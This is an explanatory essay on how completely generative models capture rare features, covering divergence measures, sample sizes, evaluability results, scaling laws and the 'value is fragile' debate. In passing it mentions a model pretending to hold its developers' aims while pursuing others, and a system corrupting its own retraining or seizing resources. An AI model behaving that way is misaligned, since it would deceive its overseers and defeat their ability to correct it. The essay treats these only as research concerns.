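# How completely generative models capture the features that matter in a domain

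## What a generative model learns and what it could leave out

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new examples of the same kind. A model trained on many photographs of faces can produce portraits of people who never lived, and other models produce text, audio, video or medical scans. For many purposes one convincing result is enough, but a hospital that wants artificial scans for teaching needs scans that include rare tumours. Similarly, a researcher who questions a language model in place of survey respondents needs unpopular opinions as well as common ones.

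Here, a feature is any property of an item that a person could care about, such as a nose, a rare sign of disease, or a minority preference. It is hard to judge by eye whether a model has captured the features that matter in its domain, because a model that has lost some of them can still produce items that look fine.

### Matching a distribution

A distribution is the set of possible items together with how often each occurs. For a fair die, it is the numbers one to six, each with a chance of one in six. For portraits, it is much harder to picture. The number of possible 64-by-64-pixel colour images has nearly 30,000 digits, and almost all of those images look like static. The distribution of portraits gives nearly all the probability to a tiny fraction of possible images, and more to common sorts of face than to uncommon ones. A sample is a single item drawn from a distribution.

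Nobody can write the distribution of portraits down. What a developer has is a finite pile of photographs, and Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out the usual way to proceed from there. They treat the photographs as independent draws from an unknown true distribution. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable settings, and its settings fix a distribution of its own. Training changes the settings so as to shrink some measure of the gap between the two. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

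$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_{\text{model}}(x)\big]$$

The formula averages, over real items, the logarithm of the ratio of an item's true probability to the probability the model gives it. The first term does not depend on the model, so shrinking the gap is equivalent to raising the average log-probability that the model gives to real items. A developer can estimate that average from the photographs alone.

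Under this measure, the gap is infinite if the model gives a probability of exactly zero to some kind of item in the real data, so training pushes the model to put at least some probability everywhere that real data lie. Lai and colleagues describe this as mode covering. The push is much weaker when the model gives an item far too little probability rather than none. Suppose that one portrait in a thousand shows an eye patch, and that a model generates such portraits one time in a million while getting everything else right. The gap is then about 0.006 in natural-log units, which is easy to overlook beside a model's other errors. This kind of training therefore protects a feature roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, regardless of how much people care about it.

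Other measures give even less protection against omissions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric, and with the two distributions swapped, it heavily penalises a model for producing things that do not occur in reality but barely penalises it for leaving out a kind of item that does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and has a fixed maximum, so the penalty for even a complete omission is limited.

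Most of the literature on completeness discussed below concerns three families of model. One is the diffusion model. To train it, a developer adds known amounts of random noise to real images, and a network learns to estimate the noise in the resulting images. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image is left. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this procedure with the way text models work.

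A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass and a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training alternates between them, and the generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that the discriminator plays no part in generation after training.

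A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. To generate text, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats.

Sampling can lose features that the network learned. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes two common sampling settings for language models. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total. A token below the cut-off cannot appear at that step, even if the network gave it some probability. Diffusion models have a milder version of this problem because they remove noise in a limited number of approximate steps, and Chen notes that the size and number of these steps can affect the output. A feature missing from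 a model's output may therefore have been lost in training or in sampling, and fixing the problem requires knowing which.

### Producing items and scoring them

A GAN contains two networks. The generator produces items, and the discriminator is a classifier that takes an existing item and returns a number. Much of the disagreement about completeness comes from saying "the model knows what a face is" without distinguishing between the two.

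Generating images and judging them require different knowledge. A classifier could separate portraits from landscapes using only skin tones and a pair of dark spots, which is far too little information to draw a face. A GAN's generator can draw convincing faces but has no output that rates a given photograph. The discriminator does rate images, but its training rewards it for separating real photographs from the generator's current output. That training doesn't determine its score for images unlike either.

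Some generative models can both produce items and score existing ones. A language model, for example, can write text and compute the probability of text that a person wrote. A high probability means the text is typical, but not necessarily good. A GAN never calculates how probable an image is, so checks that rely on probabilities don't work on it.

A generative model's samples can therefore be incomplete even when its accompanying scorer works well, and the reverse can happen too. Critics of the argument from faces asked what picture a scorer would rate as the most face-like. That question is about the scorer, so its answer doesn't show whether the generator has lost anything.

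### Four ways to be incomplete

A model that generates portraits might never produce some kinds of face. Real photographs include people with eye patches and people with vitiligo, a patchy loss of skin colour. A model could leave out both, and every picture it did produce might still pass for a photograph. Researchers call this failure "mode dropping". They use "coverage" for how much of the real variety a model can produce, and "fidelity" for how real each item looks. High fidelity is no evidence of coverage, because the faces a model produces can look real even when other kinds of face are missing.

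A model can also produce every kind of face but at the wrong rates. For example, 15% of the people in the photographs might be over 65, while only 5% of the generated people are. This hardly matters to someone who wants one picture of an old man, but it matters a good deal to someone who uses the generated faces to test a face-recognition system. A large enough error has the same practical effect as mode dropping. If the model generates a kind of face a thousand times too rarely, someone who draws a few hundred samples will probably never see it.

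A model can also generate all the right parts but combine them wrongly. Suppose a tenth of portraits show an earring in the left ear, and the same tenth show one in the right. A model that generated each ear independently would get both frequencies right but put a pair of earrings on only one face in a hundred, instead of one in ten. Counting earrings separately for each ear would not reveal the error. Eyes that look in different directions and glasses frames that change shape across the nose are errors of the same kind.

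Finally, a model may get ordinary items right and unusual ones wrong. It may do well with an adult facing the camera in good light, but badly with a head thrown back, a face half hidden by a hand, or a written request that combines two things seldom photographed together. The model still produces these cases when asked, but it gets them wrong. If the training photographs contain few or no such cases, comparing the model's output with them will not expose the failure, so a tester has to look for it deliberately.

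### Fragile value and the missing nose

The best-known argument that leaving out one thing can spoil the whole is about human values. In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. If this mind controlled the future, it might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A second mind pursues the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they refer to anything real, so it feels it has made a discovery when it has made none. A third makes real discoveries but does not experience them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

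In each case nearly everything is in place, but Yudkowsky judges that nearly all the value is gone: "A single blow and all value shatters." He claims only that more than one component is critical in this way, not that every component is. He also argues that a missing component would not re-emerge on its own. For example, he considers human boredom, which demands a steady trickle of novelty, an accident of evolution. He thinks most minds built to maximise something would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found.

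That argument is about deletion, but Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, observes that Yudkowsky at times seems to mean something broader, namely that small changes in many directions would be ruinous. Carlsmith cites a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and expects the value of the result to drop quickly as the specification mutates. The closest thing to a formal argument Carlsmith has found for this is that a slightly wrong standard may agree with the right one in familiar cases, but a very powerful search goes far beyond those cases, where the agreement breaks down. He does not think the argument is airtight, and it depends on the power of the search as much as on the error in the standard.

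Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value does not survive having one of its components set to zero. Human faces are fragile by that standard too, because a face without a nose is not a typical face. But systems that learn from examples, she argues, do not make that kind of mistake. Grace reproduces eight unselected portraits from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that displays computer-generated faces, and reports that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen and none lack a nose. She once saw a face made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such cases very rare if they cared to.

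She thinks an adult who writes down human values from memory can forget boredom in the same way that a child who draws a face from memory can forget the nose. She suspects that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the method changed. In her view, learned systems make small errors throughout instead of leaving out a whole component, and the errors shrink with more data. She makes one large exception, for a system that pretends to have the aims its developers want while holding others, and she grants that nobody knows how small an error has to be before it is harmless.

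The way generative models are trained supports her point about noses. Nearly every real portrait has one, so a model that left noses out would give almost no probability to almost all of its data, and a GAN's discriminator would catch the omission immediately. Boredom may well be similar, since people show it constantly and a system trained on records of what people do would keep encountering it. The features a model is at risk of missing are those that matter a great deal but rarely appear, and her evidence on those is thin. The website used a GAN, whose training rewards images that pass for real and only weakly penalizes omissions. One would expect such a model to produce eight good portraits whether or not it could ever draw an eye patch, and eight portraits are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a million.

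In the comments on Grace's essay, a reader restated her point more generally: models that learn a complex domain, such as faces or human values, do not leave out anything important. The reader acknowledged that it is very hard to build a classifier that withstands deliberate attempts to fool it, but considered that a separate matter. The restatement is clearer than the original about the difference between producing and scoring. It is also a much stronger claim, because "anything important" covers the eye patch as well as the nose.

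To test whether a model captures the important features, somebody has to list those features before looking at the samples. Otherwise a defender can dismiss any gap as unimportant afterwards, and a critic can always find some oddity. The tester can then compare how often each feature appears in the model's output with how often it appears in real items that the model never saw in training. The two sets should be the same size, because a small set of real photographs will also lack some rare features by chance. The comparison has to include combinations of features, since counting them one at a time would miss errors such as mismatched earrings. The tester also has to request unusual cases, because ordinary samples seldom contain them.

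Strong evidence against the claim would be a feature that people care about and that appears fairly often in the training data, but that stays missing or far too rare in the output as models and data grow. If such gaps close steadily with scale, that supports Grace's claim. A gap that a developer traces to the sampling settings is weaker evidence against it, because the network may have learned the feature and lost it only during sampling. A gap in the training photographs is also weaker evidence, because a model that matches its data perfectly has left out nothing it was shown, though the hospital that needed images of the rare tumour still lacks them.

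## Deciding what to check and how many samples are needed

No finite test can show that a generative model has left nothing out. A tester who finds every feature on a list in a million generated portraits learns nothing about features that are not on the list, and very little about features that occur less than once in a million portraits. A test can show whether a particular feature appears at roughly the right rate, so the tester has to list the features in advance and decide how large an error to tolerate for each.

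The tolerable error depends on the use. A hospital that generates scans for teaching may not mind if a harmless cyst appears in 8% of the generated scans and 10% of the real ones, but it will mind if a tumour that occurs in one real scan in 10,000 never appears. For rare features, it makes sense to state the tolerance as a ratio, such as "at least half the real rate", because a tolerance of one percentage point would allow a model to omit every feature that occurs in fewer than 1% of items.

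The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise each feature. Suppose an automatic detector wrongly reports an eye patch in one ordinary portrait in a thousand, and eye patches appear in one real portrait in 10,000. Among 30,000 generated portraits, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms, plus about three correct reports if the model produces eye patches at the real rate. If the model never produced them, the total would fall only from about 33 to 30, so a person would have to check every portrait the detector flags.

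### How many samples

Suppose a feature occurs in real data with frequency *p*, and a tester draws *n* independent samples from a model that has the frequency right. The chance that none of them shows the feature is

$$(1-p)^n$$

By this formula, a perfect model has a 37% chance of never showing a 1-in-10,000 feature in 10,000 samples, so the feature's absence is weak evidence that a model can't produce it. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*, or about 30,000 samples for this feature.

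That figure assumes that the tester already knows *p*. Often *p* can only be estimated from another sample of real photographs, which is also subject to chance. If 30,000 real photographs contain three eye patches and 30,000 generated ones contain none, chance could reasonably explain the difference. If the rates were equal, each eye patch would be equally likely to appear in either sample, and all three would be among the real photographs one time in eight. When the generated sample contains none, the real one must contain at least six for the difference to reach 5% significance in a two-sided test. To have a four-in-five chance of finding at least six, the tester needs about 80,000 images of each kind.

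It takes more data to notice that a feature is too rare than to notice that it is missing. For comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the introductory guide *Statistical primer* gives this formula for the number of items needed from each side:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 1.960 corresponds to 5% significance, and 0.842 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a feature that occurs in 1% of real items and 0.5% of generated ones, the tester needs about 4,700 samples from each side. If the model's rate were 0.75%, the tester would need about 21,800 from each. The table shows how the required sample size grows as features become rarer.

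| Rate in real data | Generated samples without the feature before its absence is significant | Samples from each side to detect that the model produces it half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 47 million |

Real samples may be harder to get than generated ones. Few hospitals have 470,000 scans of the same kind, so a tester may be able to show that a model still produces a rare tumour, but not that it does so often enough.

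Long lists of features require even more samples. If a tester checks 100 features at 5% significance each, about five will look wrong by chance even when the model is perfect. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the features, testing each at 0.05%. For a 1-in-10,000 feature, this raises the number of samples needed to establish absence from 30,000 to about 76,000. Covering a hundred times as many features therefore takes only about 2.5 times as many samples, which is a good reason to write a long list.

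### Which distances finite data can settle

Any list of features may omit one that turns out to matter, so a single number for the whole distance between a model and reality would be convenient. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) worked out which measures of distance a tester can rely on. In their framework, an algorithm receives two models and a finite sample of real data and must pick the model closer to the truth. A measure is strongly evaluable if some algorithm can do this with high probability and a small margin of error, using a sample size that can be fixed in advance without knowing the models or the truth. The algorithm can see every probability in both models, so anything impossible for it is also impossible for a tester who can only draw samples from them.

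One group of measures uses tests that give every item a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a portrait with an eye patch and 0 for any other. The distance is the largest gap, over all the tests in a set, between the average score of real items and the average score of the model's items. Whether this distance can be estimated from finite data depends on how flexible the set of tests is. For yes-or-no tests, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of items that the tests can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Tests of the form "is this image brighter than *t*?" have a VC dimension of one, because no such test gives "yes" for the dimmer of two images and "no" for the brighter. A set of 100 yes-or-no features has a VC dimension of at most six, because sorting seven items in every possible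 way would take 128 features.

Aiyer and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is finite, a tester can estimate the distance as accurately as desired. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. For a list of 100 features, a standard bound shows that about 41,500 real photographs are enough to estimate all 100 rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A similar result holds for graded tests, although they also show that no fixed collection of formulas covers the sample sizes that such tests can require. Even when a distance can be estimated in theory, doing so may be impractical.

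The guarantee limits absolute error, so it has the same weakness as the one-point tolerance described above. With ε at 0.01, a model that never draws an eye patch can pass. A tester who cares about a 1-in-10,000 feature has to count that feature directly.

If the set contains every possible yes-or-no test, the distance is called the total variation distance. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) describes it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A total variation distance of 0.02 means that no feature or combination of features is more than two percentage points too common or too rare. This is close to what a person asking about completeness wants to know, but estimating the distance requires a number of real items roughly proportional to the number of possible items, which is infeasible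 for images. The difficulty is that one possible event is "the image is one of the photographs in this sample". Every photograph in the sample belongs to that event, but even a perfect model would almost never generate one of them, so an estimate based on the sample alone would put a perfect model at about the maximum distance from the real distribution.

A tester can still choose sensibly between two models, using a method that Yatracos published in 1985. The tester takes the set of items to which model A gives more probability than model B, counts the share of real items that fall in it, and picks the model whose own probability for the set is closer to that share. Suppose that A is the better model, at distance *d* from the truth, but the method picks B. Ignoring sampling error, A's probability for the set is within *d* of the true share, so B's must be too, and the two models differ by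 at most 2*d* on the set. No set gives a larger difference between the models, so they are at most 2*d* apart overall, and B is at most 3*d* from the truth.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that no method that must choose one of the two models can guarantee a factor smaller than 3. If the method may return a new distribution, such as a mixture of the two, the best possible factor is 2. Aiyer and colleagues showed that the factor of 3 applies to every set of yes-or-no tests with unlimited VC dimension. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to graded tests, so for any distance based on bounded tests, either a tester can estimate the distance accurately or 3 is the best possible factor. The guarantee is useful only when at least one model is good. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so if the better model is more than 1/3 away from the truth,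 a guarantee with a factor of 3 holds for any model.

### Why rare events defeat KL divergence

Most training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over real items, of the log of the item's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no finite sample size is enough to compare models by this measure to within any factor, however large.

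The proof uses two models and three kinds of item, such as ordinary portraits, portraits with an eye patch and portraits with vitiligo. Both models generate ordinary portraits at the same rate. Model A generates an eye patch once in a million portraits and vitiligo practically never, while Model B does the reverse. The true distribution matches one of the models exactly, and the tester has to find out which.

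The correct model has a divergence of zero. The other model's divergence is about η*M*, where η is the true rate of the feature it neglects, here one in a million, and *M* is the logarithm of the factor by which it underestimates that rate. *M* has no upper limit. If it is two million, the divergence is 2, over 300 times as large as in the earlier example of a model that made eye patches a thousand times too rare. Yet a sample of 10,000 real photographs would contain neither rare feature 99% of the time, and the tester could then only guess which model is correct. Ten million photographs would almost certainly be enough to tell, but not for another pair of models whose features occur once in a trillion portraits. However large the sample, some pair of models has features too rare to appear in it reliably.

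The example is extreme, because an *M* of two million means a probability with more than 800,000 zeros after the decimal point. Rényi divergences, a related family that gives more weight to large ratios, have the same problem at much less extreme probabilities. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio. If a model generates a one-in-a-million feature once in 10¹⁸ portraits, the average ratio is about a million and the divergence is about 14, nearly all of it due to a feature the tester will probably never see.

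Ignoring the size of the shortfall does not solve the problem. Aiyer and colleagues also study the coverage profile, which is the share of real data that the model makes at least *N* times too rare. Suppose that *N* is 10, one kind of item makes up 90% of real data, and a model gives it a probability of 9%. All of that 90% counts as uncovered. If the true share were 89.99%, the ratio of real to model probability would fall just below 10 and none of it would count. No sample of ordinary size can distinguish 90% from 89.99%. The measure can be evaluated if the ratios stay clear of the threshold and no real item is rarer than some known minimum, but a tester looking for rare features can't safely assume that such a minimum exists.

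*Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2025) gives a more hopeful result for comparing particular models. The part of the KL divergence that does not depend on the model is very hard to estimate, but it cancels when a tester subtracts one model's divergence from another's. This leaves the average difference, over real items, between the log-probabilities that the two models assign. If the difference has a finite variance across items, the tester can compute an ordinary confidence interval for the average.

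Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One version removed noise in 50 steps and the other in 100. The 100-step version had the lower divergence, with a 90% interval of 16.63 to 17.40 for the difference. They also compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a copy that stores its settings less precisely, and found no significant difference.

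These findings are consistent with the impossibility proof, because Gao and colleagues show what happens for a fixed pair of models once the sample is large enough, while the proof concerns a sample size that would work for every pair. With the eye-patch and vitiligo models, 10,000 photographs would usually give a difference of exactly zero with no apparent uncertainty, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the models were identical. The cancellation also removes information about completeness. If both models neglect eye patches to the same degree, the comparison would not reveal this, however large the sample. To measure how far either model is from reality, the tester would have to estimate the hard part of the divergence. Gao and colleagues cite a result that the error in this estimate shrinks with sample size *n* as *n*^(−2/*d*), where *d* is the number of values that describe an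 item. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, halving the error would require multiplying the sample size by a number with 1,850 digits.

### Rare errors with large costs

How rare an error has to be depends on how much harm it does. This was the main point of AI researcher Ege Erdil's objection to Grace's argument that learned models draw faces well and might learn human values equally well. He guessed that one or two in a million portraits from the website she used would look very unrealistic. Such a portrait does almost no harm, and the developer can correct the model. But if a system were taking actions in the world, and a single bad one could cause enormous harm, the same error rate might be far too high.

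He argues that an average-case guarantee gives no worst-case bound. It limits the typical error over the situations a system usually meets, not the harm in every situation. The average error can be low even if one case in a million is a disaster, and a system that makes a million decisions a day at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one disaster each day. Even a very small total variation distance from a safe system would limit only the probability of a harmful act, not the damage it could do.

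The sample-size arithmetic supports Erdil. At 5% significance, eight good portraits rule out only error rates above about 31%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million trials without an error. Those trials must also resemble the situations the system will face. Erdil gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which he says can't handle artificial positions that never arise in normal play, so winning three million ordinary games would not reveal the weakness.

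Ronny Fernandez, who debated the point with Erdil, answered that he would be delighted with a system that went wrong one time in a million, because he had been expecting most very capable systems to aim at something worthless. Erdil replied that people would run many such systems on many decisions, so something would eventually go wrong. Fernandez was comparing the error rate with his earlier forecast, while Erdil was comparing it with what would be safe.

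A fuller answer to Erdil depends on being able to correct mistakes. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then keep retraining the system on data from real use, and it doesn't matter greatly if the system performs badly for a while when it meets something new. Christiano's formal target is that the total loss, compared with a system that has the right aims, should be at most on the order of ρ*k*√*T*. Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before a retrained system is in use, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. With ρ at 1 and *k* at 100, the bound is about 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million.

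Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple learning problems, and Christiano argues, without a proof, that neural networks should behave similarly. The bound is useless if ρ is enormous, and Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem. He also assumes that a system can't quickly corrupt its own retraining or seize resources from people, and that its developers have a good way of scoring its decisions. Scoring decisions is harder than recognising a bad face, which people can do at a glance, because they often can't tell whether an action will turn out well.

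Image generators meet these conditions better than most systems, but only for errors that somebody sees. A user can report a face made of green goo, but if a model never draws eye patches, no single image shows the error, so retraining on complaints will not fix it.

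## Reading prediction loss and scaling curves

Developers already track held-out loss, which falls as a model gets closer to the real distribution. To compute it, they keep some real data out of training and average the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each item. If a language model gives the actual next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gives a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

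### What the loss contains

If *p* is the real distribution and *q* is the model's, the held-out loss estimates a sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy *H*(*p*) is the average penalty that would remain if the model's probabilities were right, and it is above zero because the data are partly unpredictable. For example, if people follow the words "would you like some" with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, a model with those probabilities still has an average penalty of 0.611 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average penalty of 0.693 nats, and the difference of 0.082 nats is its KL divergence from the true distribution.

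The entropy of the data is the same for every model, so when the held-out loss falls by 0.1 nats, the KL divergence falls by the same amount, apart from sampling error. In this sense, a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the data distribution. The level of the loss is much harder to interpret, because a loss of 2.0 could be an entropy of 1.99 plus a KL divergence of 0.01, or an entropy of 1.0 plus a KL divergence of 1.0. Because of rare events, there is also no finite sample that can determine the KL divergence for every possible model.

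Held-out data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the loss doesn't penalise a model for lacking something that the whole collection lacks. The loss also doesn't detect features lost in sampling, because developers compute it from the network's full probabilities. GANs have no such loss. Diffusion models have a related one, the error in estimating the added noise, which gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence.

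### The 2020 scaling laws

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) that the loss falls in a regular way for very different kinds of data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict one token at a time. Their data included about 100 million web images shrunk to 8-by-8, 16-by-16 or 32-by-32 pixels, about 100 hours of web video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In the pixel-level image models, each token was the intensity of one colour in one pixel, so a 32-by-32 image was a sequence of 3,072 tokens. For comparison, they added existing results for language, including those from GPT-3.

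They varied the number of parameters (the adjustable settings in the network) and the amount of computation spent on training, and fitted one formula to the results:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *x* is the model size or the amount of computation, *x*₀ sets the scale, and α determines how fast the loss falls. The constant *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large *x* becomes, and the rest is the reducible loss. The table gives some of the fits, with losses in nats per token. The last column follows from α.

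| Data | *L*∞ fitted from model size | *L*∞ fitted from computation | Exponent α for computation | Extra computation needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 by 8 | 3.12 | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Images, 16 by 16 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Images, 32 by 32 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |
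| Language | none | none | 0.048 | 1.9 million times, for the whole loss |

The law is encouraging because the loss kept falling wherever the researchers could measure it, but the exponents are so low that removing the last of the reducible loss takes an enormous amount of computation. Henighan and colleagues estimated how much it would take to bring the reducible loss down to one nat per image. For 8-by-8 images it was about 1,900 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. For 32-by-32 images it was 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days, far more than anyone could run. Models with about a billion parameters got the reducible loss down to a few nats for 8-by-8 images, but those images are too small to show an eye patch.

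They also checked whether the smooth average hid images on which the models made no progress. They measured the loss of every 32-by-32 model on 1,000 test images, and the loss followed a similar curve at every percentile they examined, from the 1st to the 99th. It typically improved most on complex, colourful scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white images or plain backgrounds. This is good evidence that the models were improving on all common kinds of picture, but a thousand images are too few to show whether the same is true of rare ones.

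### Learning after the loss levels off

Larger generative models can keep learning useful features after the loss curve has flattened. Henighan and colleagues took the models trained on 32-by-32 images, replaced the output layer with a classifier, and continued training the whole network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with the objects in them. Above about ten million parameters, the generative loss was close to its fitted floor, but the classification error kept falling with model size along a power law. Networks that learned the labels from scratch began to overfit as they grew.

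The researchers concluded that a lot of meaningful information lies in the "last few bits" above the irreducible loss. That is plausible, because most of an image's loss comes from the exact shade of each pixel, and only a few nats come from the kind of object it shows. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely objects takes 6.9 nats, while the irreducible loss for a 32-by-32 image is about 6,800 nats. But the researchers also suggested another explanation, that generative training helps mainly by preventing a large network from overfitting the labels. If so, the larger models may not have learned more about what the pictures show. Still, the experiment shows that a flat loss curve doesn't prove that further training or scale would bring nothing of practical value.

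### Why the floor is an extrapolation

Henighan and colleagues estimated *L*∞ by choosing the value that made the formula fit best, then interpreted it as the entropy of the data. This interpretation is right only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model and an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. They also warn that their largest models had not finished training, which makes the fits against model size less reliable than those against computation.

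A fitted floor can be higher than the true entropy, as the mathematics problems show. Each problem has one correct answer, so the entropy of the answers is zero, yet the fits gave floors of 0.28 and 0.14. The test problems were harder than those in training, and the floors included the loss from whatever the models were not learning to do. A floor could also include the loss from missing a rare feature. If no model in a family learned to draw eye patches, the resulting penalty would be the same at every size, and the fit would count it as part of the irreducible loss.

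Even where the fits agree well, they don't agree closely enough to show that the models miss nothing. For 8-by-8 images, the researchers estimated a floor of 599 nats per image when they varied the amount of data and 602 when they varied computation. The difference is only half a percent, but it is about as large as the gap that remained between the best models' loss and the floor. A model's loss would also rise by about three nats if it made a feature that appears in a tenth of all images about ten trillion times too rare. For language, the researchers could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

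*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the lowest achievable loss of a diffusion model and gives methods for estimating it on large datasets. This optimum is usually above zero because noise destroys information, so a high loss may mean either that the task is hard or that the network is too small. The paper found that, in models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the power law was clearer after subtracting the optimum from the training loss. Estimating the optimum means it doesn't have to be guessed when fitting the power law, but a model that reaches it on its training data is not necessarily good, because the lowest possible loss on a finite training set is achieved by memorising the set.

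### Newer results for images and video

Henighan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models instead of more data. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes this advice partly to the earlier work's practice of estimating the results of short training runs from the intermediate losses of longer ones, which exaggerates the benefit of larger models. Yan and colleagues instead trained separate models for each compute budget, again predicting images pixel by pixel. They found that the best ratio of data to parameters for 32-by-32 images was 10 to 20 times higher than for language.

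They also found that the best recipe depended on the measure of success. The amount of data had to grow three to five times faster with computation for completing images whose lower half was missing than for classification. Their curves gave accurate forecasts within this setting. For a run with five times more computation than the earlier ones, they forecast 46.39% classification accuracy and a distance of 244 between generated and real images, and got 46.41% and 240.

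In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the company Luma AI extended the work to diffusion models that generate images from text. They trained models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters on up to about 10²² operations. The loss again followed a power law above a constant, and the best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language. Training on twice the optimal amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5% compared with the best model for the same computation, whereas training on too little raised it much more. This is useful to developers who care about rare features, because extra images give the model more examples of them with almost no increase in loss.

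The same experiments show why the loss cannot be used to measure sample quality. Chickering and colleagues generated tens of thousands of images from each model and scored them on four common metrics. All four improved predictably with computation, but the best way to divide that computation between data and parameters depended on the metric. For FID and KID, it was better to increase data much faster than parameters, while the reverse was true for CLIPScore and CMMD. Larger and longer-trained models also needed less guidance, a sampling setting that pushes an image towards its prompt. Stronger guidance tends to pull samples away from the real distribution, so this is a modest sign that coverage improves with scale.

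There is less evidence for video. Chickering and colleagues cite an earlier video study that fitted scaling laws only to models with up to 250 million parameters. They also cite concurrent work on images and video that likewise found that diffusion models need more data than language models. Henighan and colleagues earlier estimated that a model would need about 10¹³ parameters to come within a few nats of the loss floor on the last frame of a 16-frame clip.

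### Whether rare features explain the curve

One family of theories attributes the power-law scaling of loss to rare features. If those theories are right, a scaling curve shows how far into the tail of rare features a model has learned.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Each skill is either present or absent, and training adds the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that the *k*-th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to *k*^(−*s*), where *s* is slightly above 1. The reducible loss of a model with the first *n* skills then comes entirely from the skills it lacks:

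$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-s} \propto n^{-(s-1)}$$

If a model needs a fixed number of training examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it learns from *D* tokens is proportional to *D*^(1/*s*), and its reducible loss falls as *D*^(−(*s*−1)/*s*). The language models that Michaud and colleagues studied imply that *s* is about 1.08. At that value, a model trained on ten times as much data would learn about eight times as many skills, but its reducible loss would fall by only 16%.

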